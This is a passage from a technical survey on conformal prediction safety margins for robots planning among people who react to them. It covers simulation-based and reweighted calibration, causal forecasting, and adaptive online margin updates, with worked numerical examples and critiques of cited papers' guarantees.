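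This has an advantage over bounds that use only total variation distance. If every pedestrian swerves 5 centimetres further, nearly all the scores change, and the total variation distance can be close to 1. But with ε = 0.05 metres, a slightly larger margin covers the change completely.

The allowance for a change of policy has the same form, with ρ = 0 and ε = κ|r_next − r|, but the engineer finds ε differently. *When Environments Shift* estimates the distance from a small amount of data from the new conditions, or calculates a bound from the accuracy of its generative model. The robot observes a quantity that describes the conditions, such as traffic density, and the model then generates artificial scores for those conditions. The margin therefore has to cover only the difference between the artificial and real scores, which is usually smaller than the difference between the old and new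 conditions.

In the paper's simulation, a car drives along a two-lane corridor with two other agents, in ten environments that differ more and more from the calibration data. When the car planned its whole path at the start, margins calibrated once on old data led to frequent safety violations, and margins from artificial scores without the added distance led to some. Both versions with the added distance kept coverage at 90 percent or more, with almost no violations. Replanning prevented many collisions even when the margins had lost their coverage, so it can hide a calibration problem.

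*When Environments Shift* leaves reactions to the robot's own plans for future work. In principle, an engineer could include them by choosing an ε large enough for every policy the planner might adopt, but this would require a large margin. In the first crossing, κ = 0.6 and the margin can range from 0 to 2 metres. An engineer who has measured 0.2 metres at a margin of 2 would have to add 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 metres, giving a fixed margin of 1.4 metres. The iterative rule adds only enough for the change it makes, and reaches 0.875 metres after one update and 0.805 after two. The fixed margin needs just one batch of episodes and no further changes of policy, which may be worth the extra half metre where there is plenty of space.

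## Predicting the reaction before the robot acts

The methods so far need episodes driven under a policy close to the one the robot will use next. An engineer who can predict how people will respond to a plan can calibrate for that plan before the robot carries it out. The prediction can come from a simulator, from reweighted old episodes, or from a forecaster and margins that take the robot's plan into account.

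### Simulating the response to a candidate plan

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, run a small crowd simulation every time the robot plans.

1. Forecast everyone's positions for the next five time steps, which cover 1.25 seconds, and plan a path with a margin of zero.
2. Simulate several episodes in which the robot follows this path exactly. The simulated people start where the real ones now stand, walk toward randomly drawn goals, and avoid the robot and each other.
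3. Run the forecaster on the simulated episodes and compute a margin for each look-ahead step from its errors.
4. Plan again with these margins. The cost function penalizes departures from the previous plan.
5. Return to step 2 until the plan and the margins stop changing or the rounds run out, then execute the last plan.

This is repeated recalibration done in a simulator instead of on the street. The penalty in step 4 has the same purpose as Binny and Dixit's smoothing, but here a margin that is too small in an early round endangers nobody. The margins also adjust to the robot's situation. In one test run, they grew while the robot passed through the crowd and shrank afterwards.

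Huang and colleagues' method calibrates the last plan's margins on the plan before it, so stopping early can leave margins that don't suit the last plan. In the invented crossing, without the penalty, a robot that stops after two rounds drives with a margin of 0.6 metres when it needs 0.9. Simulating the last plan once more would reveal this before the robot moves.

In the main test, the robot crossed a simulated crowd of ten people in 100 cases, with a permitted miss rate of 0.05 per look-ahead step. Huang and colleagues compared their method with margins from a simulated crowd that contained no robot, and with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin during the trip. The strict adaptive version counts everyone's forecast as a miss whenever one person's is. The robot replanned after either one step or all five planned steps.

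| Method | Coverage, five steps | Success, five steps | Time (s), five steps | Coverage, one step | Success, one step | Time (s), one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd without a robot | 0.85 | 0.99 | 11.35 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 11.25 |
| Adaptive, strict | 0.91 | 0.98 | 11.66 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 12.95 |
| Interaction-aware | 0.93 | 0.98 | 11.12 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 11.33 |

When the robot took five steps before replanning, the interaction-aware method had the highest coverage and the shortest trips. Its success rate was no better, since 0.98 and 0.99 differ by a single run. When the robot replanned after every step, the strict adaptive method had higher coverage but slower trips. In that case the robot replaces its plan after a quarter of a second, so real people never respond to the whole plan, whereas the simulated people did.

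### What the simulated test leaves open

The calibration simulator and the test both used the collision-avoidance rule ORCA to move the simulated people. The predicted reaction was therefore correct by construction, apart from the people's goals, which the calibration simulator draws at random. Huang and colleagues say this is why one round did as well as three or ten, and they expect real people to require more rounds.

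However, more rounds cannot correct a wrong simulator. Suppose simulated pedestrians follow T(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r, while real ones need 0.3 metres more at every margin. The procedure settles at 0.8 metres, but real pedestrians require 1.1 metres at that margin. Further rounds only bring the margin closer to 0.8, although it would settle at 1.0 with real pedestrians.

The method's joint guarantee is also empty at the reported setting. If the rounds converge and the planner finds a solution, the theorem bounds the probability that the robot keeps clear of all N people at all T_pred look-ahead steps by

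1 − αN·T_pred.

With α = 0.05, ten people and five steps, the bound 1 − αN·T_pred is 1 − 0.05 × 10 × 5 = −1.5. The paper compares its coverage figures with a floor of 0.75 (1 − 0.05 × 5), which applies to the forecast for one person over five steps. Coverage exceeded this floor even with margins from a crowd without a robot, so exceeding it is not evidence that a method handles reactions. If each of ten forecasts holds with probability 0.93 and misses are independent, all ten hold about 48 percent of the time.

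Guaranteeing 90 percent joint coverage with this formula would require α = 0.002, and thus at least 499 calibration scores per look-ahead step. Huang and colleagues got many scores from few episodes by treating the errors of all simulated people as exchangeable, and found that two simulated episodes did about as well as 64. But people in the same episode share one encounter with the robot, so their errors are related. The engineer could instead score each simulated episode by its largest error over all people and look-ahead steps. Nine episodes are then enough for a finite margin at 90 percent joint coverage, and with 64 episodes the margin is the 59th smallest score. This margin is larger, and the guarantee still holds only for people who behave like the simulated ones.

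A gap between simulation and reality may go unnoticed. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes this problem for cameras that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation. Labels exist only for synthetic images, and real images produce larger errors, so the prediction regions can be too small and still look plausible. For crowds, *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) recommends at least validating forecasters on recordings with a robot present, because people's motion depends on the robot's body and behavior.

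A learned model can replace the hand-written rule. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) simulates the automated car following its plan one step at a time, while a behavior model trained on recorded data moves the surrounding vehicles in response. This may make the simulated reactions more realistic, but the model has little to learn from if the recordings contain few encounters with a car that drives like the automated one.

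The engineer can check any simulator by freezing the whole procedure, including the forecaster, the simulator and the number of rounds, and counting misses in real episodes, as with a frozen margin. If the simulated margins are too small, the engineer can multiply them all by one factor calibrated on real episodes. Changing the factor changes the policy, so the engineer has to recalibrate again, but the simulator may already account for much of the reaction.

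### Reweighting old episodes

Real episodes contain other agents' actual reactions, and an engineer can reuse these episodes for a new policy by giving more weight to the ones that it would produce more often than the old policy did. This requires both policies to choose their commands partly at random, with known probabilities.

Let s₁, s₂, … be the positions of everyone in an episode and a₁, a₂, … the robot's commands. Under a policy π, the episode has the probability

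p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂, a₂) × …

The factors p(s₂|s₁, a₁) and so on contain the people's response, which the engineer does not know. The same factors appear under the old and the new policy, because people respond to what the robot does and not to the rule that produced it. They cancel when the engineer divides one probability by the other, and the weight of the episode is

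w = π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × π_new(a₂|s₂)/π_old(a₂|s₂) × …

Every term is a property of the robot's own software. The cancellation fails if people learn to expect a policy and respond differently to the same command.

The margin is now a weighted quantile of the old scores and the new episode's score, which is still unknown and so is set to infinity. If the old weights add up to W, the margin is finite only when the new episode's weight is at most Wα/(1 − α), which is W/9 for α = 0.1.

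*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for several interacting agents. Earlier methods predicted a single number, such as a reward, for a single agent. The paper builds on a method for one-step decisions that left the action out of its prediction, so it had to average over actions using an estimated model of the response. Kuipers and colleagues include the robot's actions in the predicted sequence, which gives the exact ratio above, then remove them from the final prediction region.

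The new episode's weight depends on commands the robot has not yet given. Checking every possible future is infeasible, so Kuipers and colleagues use the largest weight of any trajectory inside the region. A larger weight can only widen the region, so this choice is safe if they find the true maximum. They search for it with a learned model of the other agents, but the search can miss the maximum, and the region may then be too small.

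### How quickly the weights become useless

Suppose the robot accelerates with probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.6 under the new one. The ratio is 1.2 for each step where it accelerates and 0.8 for each step where it does not. An episode with 20 accelerations in a row therefore has a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. To allow for such an episode with α = 0.1, the weights of the old episodes must add up to about 345, which takes roughly 345 episodes because the weights average 1. With 40 steps, the largest weight is about 1,470, and the robot needs more than 13,000 episodes.

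Most episodes have far smaller weights, but even the typical loss grows with episode length. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such ratios across the sciences, shows that the average squared weight grows exponentially with the number of steps when the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed. Dividing the number of episodes by this average roughly gives the equivalent number of unweighted episodes. In the example, the average is 1.04²⁰, or 2.2, so 1,000 episodes are equivalent to about 460 unweighted ones.

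The method fails with a deterministic planner, which gives probability 1 to one command and 0 to all others. If a new margin changes the command, every old episode gets a weight of zero, and computing the new episode's weight would require dividing by zero.

Adding known noise to the commands makes the ratio finite but may not help much. Suppose the speed command has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, and the new margin shifts the command by 0.05 metres per second in each of 20 steps of a tenth of a second. The car's position after two seconds shifts by only 10 centimetres, but the average squared weight is e⁵, or about 148, so 1,000 weighted episodes give about as much information as seven unweighted ones.

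Drawing the margin itself at random once per episode avoids the long product. If the engineer draws it uniformly between 0.8 and 1.6 metres and wants to know about margins between 0.8 and 1.0, episodes with margins in that range get a weight of 4 and all others get 0, regardless of episode length. This also works with a deterministic planner, but it gives no information about margins below 0.8 metres.

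An action that the old policy never takes has no recorded response, so the ratio does not exist for episodes that contain it. The old and new distributions of episodes still overlap unless practically every new episode contains the action, although Chen and colleagues conclude that such a gap leaves them with nothing in common. If 2 percent of new episodes contain it, the engineer can count them all as misses, calibrate the others for a miss rate of 8 percent, and stay within 10 percent overall.

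### Results and later work

Kuipers and colleagues tested the method with three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Under a new policy, one agent moved down more often. With forecasts 12 steps ahead and a target of 95 percent, ordinary calibration already fell short when the added probability of moving down was 0.1. Reweighting met the target for added probabilities up to 0.2, but fell slightly below it beyond that because the search had underestimated the largest weight.

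The region was infinite in up to 6.6 percent of the test cases. An infinite region always covers the actual motion, so these cases raise the measured coverage without helping a planner.

In a simulated car race with forecasts only four steps ahead, the largest reported policy change reduced coverage to 93.0 percent without reweighting, compared with 95.5 percent with it. Calibrating on the new policy's own data gave 94.2 percent, so the shift had lowered coverage by little more than a percentage point. The paper omits results for larger changes, where the weights can grow until the prediction region is useless.

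None of these regions was used in a planner. In a planner, the new policy depends on the margin, so the engineer has to choose a candidate r first, then compute the weights for π(r) and find the weighted quantile. Repeating this for several candidates estimates the response curve T(r) from a single set of old episodes, at least near the old policy. The smallest r that is at least as large as its estimated T(r) is a candidate for the settled margin, but it still has to be checked on fresh episodes. Cherenson and Panagou note that the method's guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration samples.

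Later work deals with the ratio in other ways. Prinster and colleagues keep it within a chosen limit, as described earlier. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) studies learned models that predict the next state of the world. A new policy changes the situations the robot encounters and the actions it chooses in them, so the weights have to account for both. Kuipers and colleagues avoid the change in situations by letting the policy switch only after the observed part of the episode.

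The engineer can also replace the long product with the ratio of how often each situation and action occurs in the long run. According to Chen and colleagues, this ratio does not grow with the length of the episode. But the engineer must estimate the ratio, and it preserves only long-run averages, which do not determine how often a whole episode passes without a miss.

### Forecasting with the robot's plan as an input

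A forecaster that takes the robot's plan as an input can predict the swerve instead of relying on the margin to cover it. If it does this well, its errors depend less on how the robot drives, and the response curve flattens. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains such a model by adding some agents' future paths to its inputs. Most forecasters still ignore the plan, according to *INTERACT* (2026), which adapts an existing traffic model to use the plan without retraining.

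Training on recordings creates a problem because a recorded car's motion was a response to the people around it. Suppose another driver yields in half of all encounters, and the recorded car goes first in 90 percent of those encounters and 10 percent of the rest. Then the other driver yielded in 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90 percent of the recordings in which the car goes first. But a robot that decides to go first without waiting for a sign that the other driver will yield will meet a yielding driver only half the time, unless its own movement persuades more drivers to yield.

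Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, describe this as the difference between observing a motion and setting it. Let x_t be the robot's state at step t and y_t the other driver's. Conditioning on an observed robot path weighs each possible path of the other driver by the product over all steps of

p(y_t | past) × p(x_t | past).

Setting the robot's path removes the second factor, because the robot follows the plan whatever the other driver does. If the engineer leaves that factor in, the forecast gives extra probability to behavior that would have made the robot's motion likely, such as the other driver yielding when the robot is about to accelerate.

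In a simulated example from Tang and colleagues, two cars start 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car moves at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot then accelerates hard to 10 metres per second. The forecast conditioned on this path showed the human always yielding and the cars never colliding. When Tang and colleagues simulated the robot carrying out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and when the human did yield, they braked much later than forecast.

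The misleading forecaster scores better on ordinary accuracy tests because the recordings contain the same relationship between the two drivers' motions. Conformal calibration on those recordings would not reveal the error either. Its margin would be valid for robot paths that arose as they did in the data, but could be too small for a path the planner imposes.

Tang and colleagues propose a test based on timing. When the robot sets its path, where it goes in the third second cannot affect where a person stands in the first. The test measures how much the later part of the robot's path improves the forecast of other agents' earlier motion. They found that the well-known forecaster Trajectron++ fails this test. Feeding in the plan step by step, so that each forecast position uses only earlier robot motion, fixes this particular problem.

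Giving the model the robot's planned action as an input does not correct for causes missing from the data. For example, if drivers wave to each other before one goes first and the recordings omit the wave, the model will still overestimate how often going first makes the other driver yield. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that taking an action as an input does not establish how the world would respond to an action that was not taken. Establishing this requires causal assumptions or, where it is safe, episodes in which the robot chooses its action at random.

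### Margins for each region of the joint state

In *SPARC*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calibrate on the joint state of a car and a pedestrian. Their forecaster uses the past positions of both and the car's past speeds. The cars in their generated data drove at constant speeds drawn at random between 0 and 15 metres per second. These cars did not respond to the pedestrian, so observing their motion is equivalent to setting it.

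The weakness is that the margin is the same for all states. The deployed controller brakes and accelerates near the pedestrian, so it encounters a different mix of states than the calibration cars did. Suppose forecasts miss in 5 percent of distant encounters and 55 percent of close ones. If a tenth of the calibration encounters are close, the overall miss rate is 10 percent. If the controller's driving raises that share to three tenths, the miss rate with the same margin is 20 percent.

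In simulation, *SPARC* reduced collisions from 10.80 percent of runs without a margin to 1.62 percent with a margin and a permitted miss rate of 0.15. The paper does not report coverage under the deployed controller, so the lower collision rate does not show that the margin remained valid.

In a later paper from the same group, *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compute a separate margin for each region of the input space. Their forecaster takes the current positions and the planned controls as inputs. They assume that its error distribution for a given input is the same under every policy, so a new policy changes only how often each input occurs. Computing a margin per region prevents many easy cases from making the margin too small for a few difficult ones.

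Inputs still vary within a region. Let L_R limit how much the error distribution changes, in total variation distance, per unit of distance between inputs, and let Δ be the region's diameter. The two policies' error distributions within the region then differ by at most L_RΔ, and the margin becomes the region's quantile at

1 − α + L_RΔ.

A finite guaranteed margin requires L_RΔ to be below α. With α = 0.1 and L_R = 0.05 per metre, a region one metre across uses the 95 percent quantile, while a region two metres across has no finite guaranteed margin.

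Smaller regions require more data in total because each region needs at least 19 exchangeable scores at the 95 percent quantile. Dividing four quantities, such as the distance, the pedestrian's position and the car's current and planned speed, into ten intervals each creates 10,000 regions, which need at least 190,000 scores even if the scores are spread evenly. Wang, Feng and colleagues used 200,000 calibration cases. If such cases come from overlapping windows of the same trajectories, as the paper suggests they can, they provide less information than 200,000 independent cases would.

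Planning becomes circular again because the margin depends on the region, the region depends on the plan, and the plan depends on the margin. The algorithm looks up the margins for the current plan, optimizes the plan with those margins held fixed, and then looks up the margins for the new plan. If the new plan violates its own margins, the algorithm returns the previous plan. So if the initial plan is safe, the returned plan always satisfies its own margins.

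In 200 simulated crossings with five pedestrians, the car succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for an adaptive baseline. It also drove faster, averaging 8.39 metres per second compared with 7.04. Planning took about 110 milliseconds per step, slightly longer than the 100-millisecond control period. With a different model of the car's motion, both methods succeeded every time.

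In further tests, the car collided in about 3.5 percent of runs with L_R set to zero, and raising L_R reduced this to 0.3 percent. Larger regions mixed the few high-speed cases with many slower ones, which made the high-speed margins too small and increased collisions. The same pedestrian model generated the calibration data and the tests, so these results do not show whether the assumption of an unchanged error distribution holds for real people. Wang, Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the error distribution can change abruptly where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing. L_R is large there, and the regions have to be very small.

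### Choosing by the data at hand

Suppose the engineer in the invented crossing example has 1,000 real episodes driven with a margin of 1.2 metres and wants to know whether 0.9 metres would be safe. A simulator can test 0.9 metres immediately, and it is the best choice if it reproduces the errors already recorded at 1.2 metres and at one or two other margins. Reproducing the errors at 1.2 metres alone is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate at 0.9 metres, because the pedestrian hardly swerves at 1.2 metres and a simulator that leaves out swerving could match those errors just as well.

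Reweighting does not require a model of the pedestrian, but it cannot use these episodes if the planner was deterministic. It is the better choice when a fleet already varies its margin at random and some of its episodes used margins near 0.9 metres.

With a margin of 0.9 metres, the car passes 1.9 metres from the forecast position instead of 2.2 metres. Region-wise margins are useful if the recordings contain enough encounters at that distance, for each relevant speed, in which the car's motion did not depend on a sign that the pedestrian would yield. A large archive from many streets may contain enough of these encounters, but 1,000 crossings by one cautious car probably do not.

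## Updating the margin while the robot is moving

If an engineer has neither suitable episodes nor a trustworthy simulator, the robot can correct its margin during the trip. It soon sees where people went, so it can widen the margin after a miss and narrow it otherwise. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule for doing this, with a guarantee that holds regardless of where the forecast errors come from.

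### The update rule

Ordinary calibration puts the permitted miss rate α into the rank formula once. Adaptive conformal inference puts in a working miss rate α_t instead, which changes after every forecast, while α remains the target. If "miss" is 1 when the actual motion left the margin and 0 when it did not, the rule is

α_next = α_t + γ(α − miss),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a covered forecast raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore cancels nine covered forecasts, and the working rate stays level only if one forecast in ten misses.

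The table follows six forecasts. For simplicity, the margin always comes from the same 100 earlier errors, spaced evenly from 0.01 to 1 metre. A real robot would keep replacing the oldest errors with the newest.

| Forecast | Working miss rate | Margin (m) | Actual error (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.91 | 0.95 | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.96 | 0.98 | miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.60 | covered |
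| 4 | 0.015 | 1.00 | 1.10 | miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | infinite | 0.80 | covered |
| 6 | −0.025 | infinite | 0.50 | covered |

Three early misses push the working rate below zero, where the rule makes the margin infinite. Each covered forecast then adds 0.005 to the rate, and the margin becomes finite again at the thirteenth forecast, when the rate is back at 0.010.

### Why the guarantee survives a reaction

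Adding up the updates over N forecasts gives

α_{N+1} = α_1 + γ(αN − number of misses),

and therefore

number of misses = αN + (α_1 − α_{N+1})/γ.

The working rate can never fall below −γ. Once it is below zero, the margin is infinite, so the next forecast cannot miss and the rate rises, and a single miss lowers it by less than γ. It follows that

number of misses ≤ αN + (α_1 + γ)/γ.

In the example, the last term is 0.15/0.05 = 3, so 1,000 forecasts produce at most 103 misses. A symmetric argument limits how cautious the rule can be. When the working rate exceeds 1, the prediction region is empty and every forecast misses, so the rate cannot rise past 1 + γ. The 1,000 forecasts in the example therefore produce at least 81 misses.

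The proof uses only addition and the fact that an infinite margin never misses. It doesn't need exchangeable scores, a frozen policy or a known loop gain. The count stays at or below 103 even if the pedestrian in the crossing swerves because of the margin, gets used to the car over the months, or tries to walk wherever the forecast is wrong. None of the methods described so far guarantees this. But this method guarantees only long-run coverage, an average over the whole stream of forecasts, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls a weaker guarantee.

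Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of 12 stocks. Its coverage over any two years of trading stayed near 90 percent, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed miss rate failed badly. Stock prices did not respond to the prediction intervals, so the test shows how well the rule works under outside shifts but not when agents react to the forecasts.

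### Margins for forecasts several steps ahead

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) builds the rule into a planner. In the paper's model, the other agents' motion can depend on the robot's path. For example, a pedestrian may stop when a robot comes too close. The planner uses only errors from the current trip, so it needs no calibration episodes.

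A planner needs margins for several look-ahead steps, but the robot can't score a forecast for half a second ahead until half a second has passed. It therefore scores old forecasts. Let y_t be a person's position at time t and ŷ_{t|t−τ} the position that the robot forecast τ steps earlier. The score is

‖y_t − ŷ_{t|t−τ}‖.

Each look-ahead step τ has its own working miss rate and its own margin r_τ. At every time step, the robot observes where everyone is, scores the forecasts that have come due, updates the working rates and the margins, and then finds a path with

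‖x_{t+τ} − ŷ_{t+τ|t}‖ ≥ d + r_τ for every look-ahead step τ.

Dixit and colleagues prove that the probability of keeping the safe distance d, averaged over N time steps, is at least

1 − α − (α_1 + γ)/(γN).

The last term is the permitted excess from the counting argument, divided by N. The rest of the proof uses the geometry of the planning constraint, as it does with a fixed margin.

The theorem covers only forecasts one step ahead. For longer forecasts, the rule compares each error with the current margin, although the planner used an older margin when it relied on that forecast. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that past and future errors do not have the same distribution, but still consider past errors a good measure of future ones. Their drone replans 20 times a second, so one step lasts 0.05 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 7 centimetres, and the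 drone can hardly change its own position.

The long-run bound would extend to each longer look-ahead step if the robot stored each margin with its forecast and later checked the error against that stored margin. The updates would then add up as before. The only difference is that several forecasts are still pending when the working rate drops below zero, and all of them may miss. The permitted excess therefore grows from α_1/γ + 1 to α_1/γ + τ, or from 3 misses to 12 in the example for forecasts ten steps ahead. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) also gives a multi-step guarantee by staggering the updates while outcomes are pending, but its guarantee covers errors in a robot's model of its own motion.

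### What replaces an infinite margin

The theorem also assumes that the planner finds a path at every time step, but no path keeps an infinite distance from anyone. Dixit and colleagues therefore replace the infinite margin with the largest physically possible error, based on how hard the other agent can accelerate. The proof still works if this maximum is correct. If the engineer sets it for adults at walking pace and a child sprints past, forecasts can miss even at the largest margin, and the theorem no longer bounds the number of misses.

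*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead sets the largest margin to a high quantile of the scores from calibration episodes. The system starts with that margin, which is more cautious than the usual starting point, and narrows it as new data come in. Because the largest margin is a quantile rather than a physical limit, some errors exceed it even without a shift, and other agents' reactions to the robot can make such errors common.

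In practice, Dixit and colleagues also reset a negative working rate to zero, which weakens the guarantee. In the worked example, a rate of −0.035 takes nine covered forecasts to reach 0.010, where the margin is finite again, but a rate reset to zero takes only two. If every forecast with a finite margin then misses, the miss rate is one in three instead of one in ten. The engineer can rule out this worst case by limiting only the margin and letting the working rate go negative.

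### The drone and the frisbee

Dixit and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone that has to dodge a frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each permitted miss rate. They compared its method of estimating forecast uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples past data, and a Kalman filter, which assumes errors follow a bell curve.

| Permitted miss rate and method | Runs with a feasible plan (%) | Frisbee avoided in those runs (%) | Average closest distance |
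|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025: adaptive margins | 83.8 | 99.2 | 2.91 |
| 0.025: bootstrap | 87.4 | 100 | 14.2 |
| 0.025: Kalman filter | 97.1 | 100 | 5.27 |
| 0.05: adaptive margins | 80.9 | 100 | 2.74 |
| 0.05: bootstrap | 90.3 | 100 | 4.97 |
| 0.05: Kalman filter | 97.6 | 100 | 4.25 |

With adaptive margins, the drone passed closer to the frisbee and so made smaller detours. At a permitted miss rate of 0.05, it avoided the frisbee in every run where the planner found a path, but the planner failed to find one in 191 of 1,000 runs, compared with 97 for the bootstrap and 24 for the Kalman filter.

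Dixit and colleagues say the margin jumps suddenly when the step size is too large. The small amount of data probably contributed too, because the drone used only the last 30 measurements. At these miss rates, the margin is the largest or second-largest of about 30 errors, so one bad forecast can change it a lot.

The frisbee does not react to the drone, and the forecast errors came from applying a linear forecaster to its curved flight. The simulations therefore test how the margin responds to a poor forecaster. They do not test the theorem's main advantage, which is that it still holds when agents react to the margin.

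### When margin and behavior chase each other

Gibbs and Candès describe the choice of step size γ as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. They used γ = 0.005 and recommend larger steps where conditions change faster. With α = 0.1, lowering the working rate from 0.10 to 0.01 takes 20 misses in a row at γ = 0.005 and two at γ = 0.05. A five-second crossing with ten forecasts a second should produce about five misses in 50 forecasts, so the smaller step hardly changes the working rate within one crossing. The engineer can carry the working rate over from trip to trip, or accept the lower stability of a larger step.

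With agents that react, a larger step can also start a chase, in which people calm down after each miss widens the margin and swerve again once it has shrunk. This is easiest to follow in a simpler rule that moves the margin directly:

r_next = r + η(miss − α),

where the step size η is in metres. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use this rule. It is the proportional part of conformal PID control, a method that Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani adapted in 2023 from the standard industrial controller. A full PID controller also responds to accumulated past errors and to the current trend.

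The car in the earlier example passes in front of the pedestrian when its margin is below 0.7 metres, and behind otherwise. Suppose it updates the margin after each crossing, with η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. At 0.65 metres, the car passes in front and the margin fails to cover the forecast error, so the margin rises to 1.10 metres. The car then passes behind the pedestrian nine times. The margin covers the error each time and shrinks by 0.05 metres, which brings it back to 0.65 metres, and the car passes in front again.

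The cycle never ends, and coverage is exactly 90 percent. A smaller step of 0.05 metres keeps the margin in a narrower range, between 0.695 and 0.74 metres, but one crossing in ten still ends in a miss. Freezing the margin at 0.7 metres would prevent every miss. The adaptive rule can't stay at 0.7 metres, because it keeps narrowing any margin that produces fewer misses than permitted.

For a planner without such jumps, the step size acts like the smoothing weight in repeated recalibration. Let f be the number of percentage points by which the miss rate falls for each extra centimetre of margin, with behavior held fixed. This equals the density of the errors near the margin, per metre. If the response curve has slope s there, one update multiplies the remaining distance to the settled margin, on average, by

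1 − ηf(1 − s).

This is the earlier factor with w = ηf. If η = 0.05 and f = 1, then w = 0.05. In the first crossing, where s = −0.5, each update then removes 7.5 percent of the remaining distance.

Delayed reactions can make the margin's swings grow instead of shrink. For the pedestrian who reacts three times as strongly as the first (s = −1.5), the margin converges at any weight below 0.8 if the pedestrian responds immediately. If the errors depend on the margin from ten steps earlier, the weight must be below about 0.18. For the first pedestrian, the swings can't grow, however long the delay, as long as the weight is at most 1, because the loop gain is below 1.

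As with smoothing, smaller steps cannot help where the response curve has a slope above +1, and the margin can then grow until it reaches the physical limit. Huang, Sharma and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the robot's policy to be "eventually safe", which means that if the margin stays above some level for long enough, the miss rate over that time must fall below the permitted rate. A car that slows down when its margin is large will often meet this condition.

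*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption. Its rule multiplies the margin by a factor after each forecast, and its theorem requires the miss rate to fall steadily as the margin grows. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how people react.

Liang and colleagues also start adapting the margins only when it seems necessary. The robot first measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between its new errors and the calibration errors, and keeps the calibrated margins unless the difference is significant.

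### Running several step sizes at once

An engineer who doesn't know how quickly people's behavior will change can avoid choosing a single step size γ. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run several copies of the rule side by side, each with a different γ. Copies whose recent working rates fitted the errors well gain weight, and the weighted average of all the working rates sets the margin. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists the steps of the procedure. One of them spreads a small share of the total weight evenly over all copies, so that a step size that did badly on a calm street can regain weight when the street gets busy.

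The drone used this method, called dynamically tuned adaptive conformal inference, with ten step sizes between 0.0008 and 0.13. The counting argument applies to each copy but not directly to their average. According to *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), the long-run guarantee for the average holds when the size of the shift decays over time. The shift does not decay if the margin and the other agents' behavior keep changing in response to each other.

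### Changing the margin's shape

A circular margin wastes space when the errors lie mostly along one direction. If a forecaster often misjudges how fast people walk but rarely where they are heading, the errors lie along the direction of travel, and a circle that covers them also blocks free space on both sides of the path.

Tumu and colleagues periodically fit a new convex shape to the densest part of the recent errors, and at every step they update the threshold that sets its size. A new shape changes every score, so the old threshold no longer suits it and coverage can suddenly jump or drop, which they call "coverage shock". To reduce it, their method rescores recent observations under the new shape and reruns the threshold updates on them.

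They tested this in 50 runs of 6,000 steps each, using eight simulated agents that respond to increasingly distant neighbors over time. The target was 90 percent.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Average area (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 3.0 | 0.71 |
| Several step sizes, fixed shape | 80.0 | 52.67 |
| Adaptive shape, without rescoring | 87.9 | 73.47 |
| Adaptive shape, with rescoring | 91.6 | 43.56 |

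The fixed margin's failure shows that a gradual change in behavior can completely invalidate old calibration data. Even the best method's region was as large as a circle with a radius of 3.7 metres, which would leave a planner little room in a street. Updating the threshold took under 0.1 milliseconds, and fitting a new shape took about 100 milliseconds.

The proof for changing shapes holds only if the disturbance from each change fades on average, as it does when the errors settle into a stable pattern. No planner used the regions in these tests, so the agents could not respond to them. If people responded to a new shape, the pattern of errors might keep changing.

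*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) uses ellipses, which need less computation. For each person and look-ahead step, the robot keeps a running estimate of how the errors spread in each direction. This estimate sets the ellipse's orientation and proportions, and the rule with several step sizes sets its area. The robot stores the shape with each forecast and updates the estimate only after scoring that forecast's error, so no error affects the shape used to score it.

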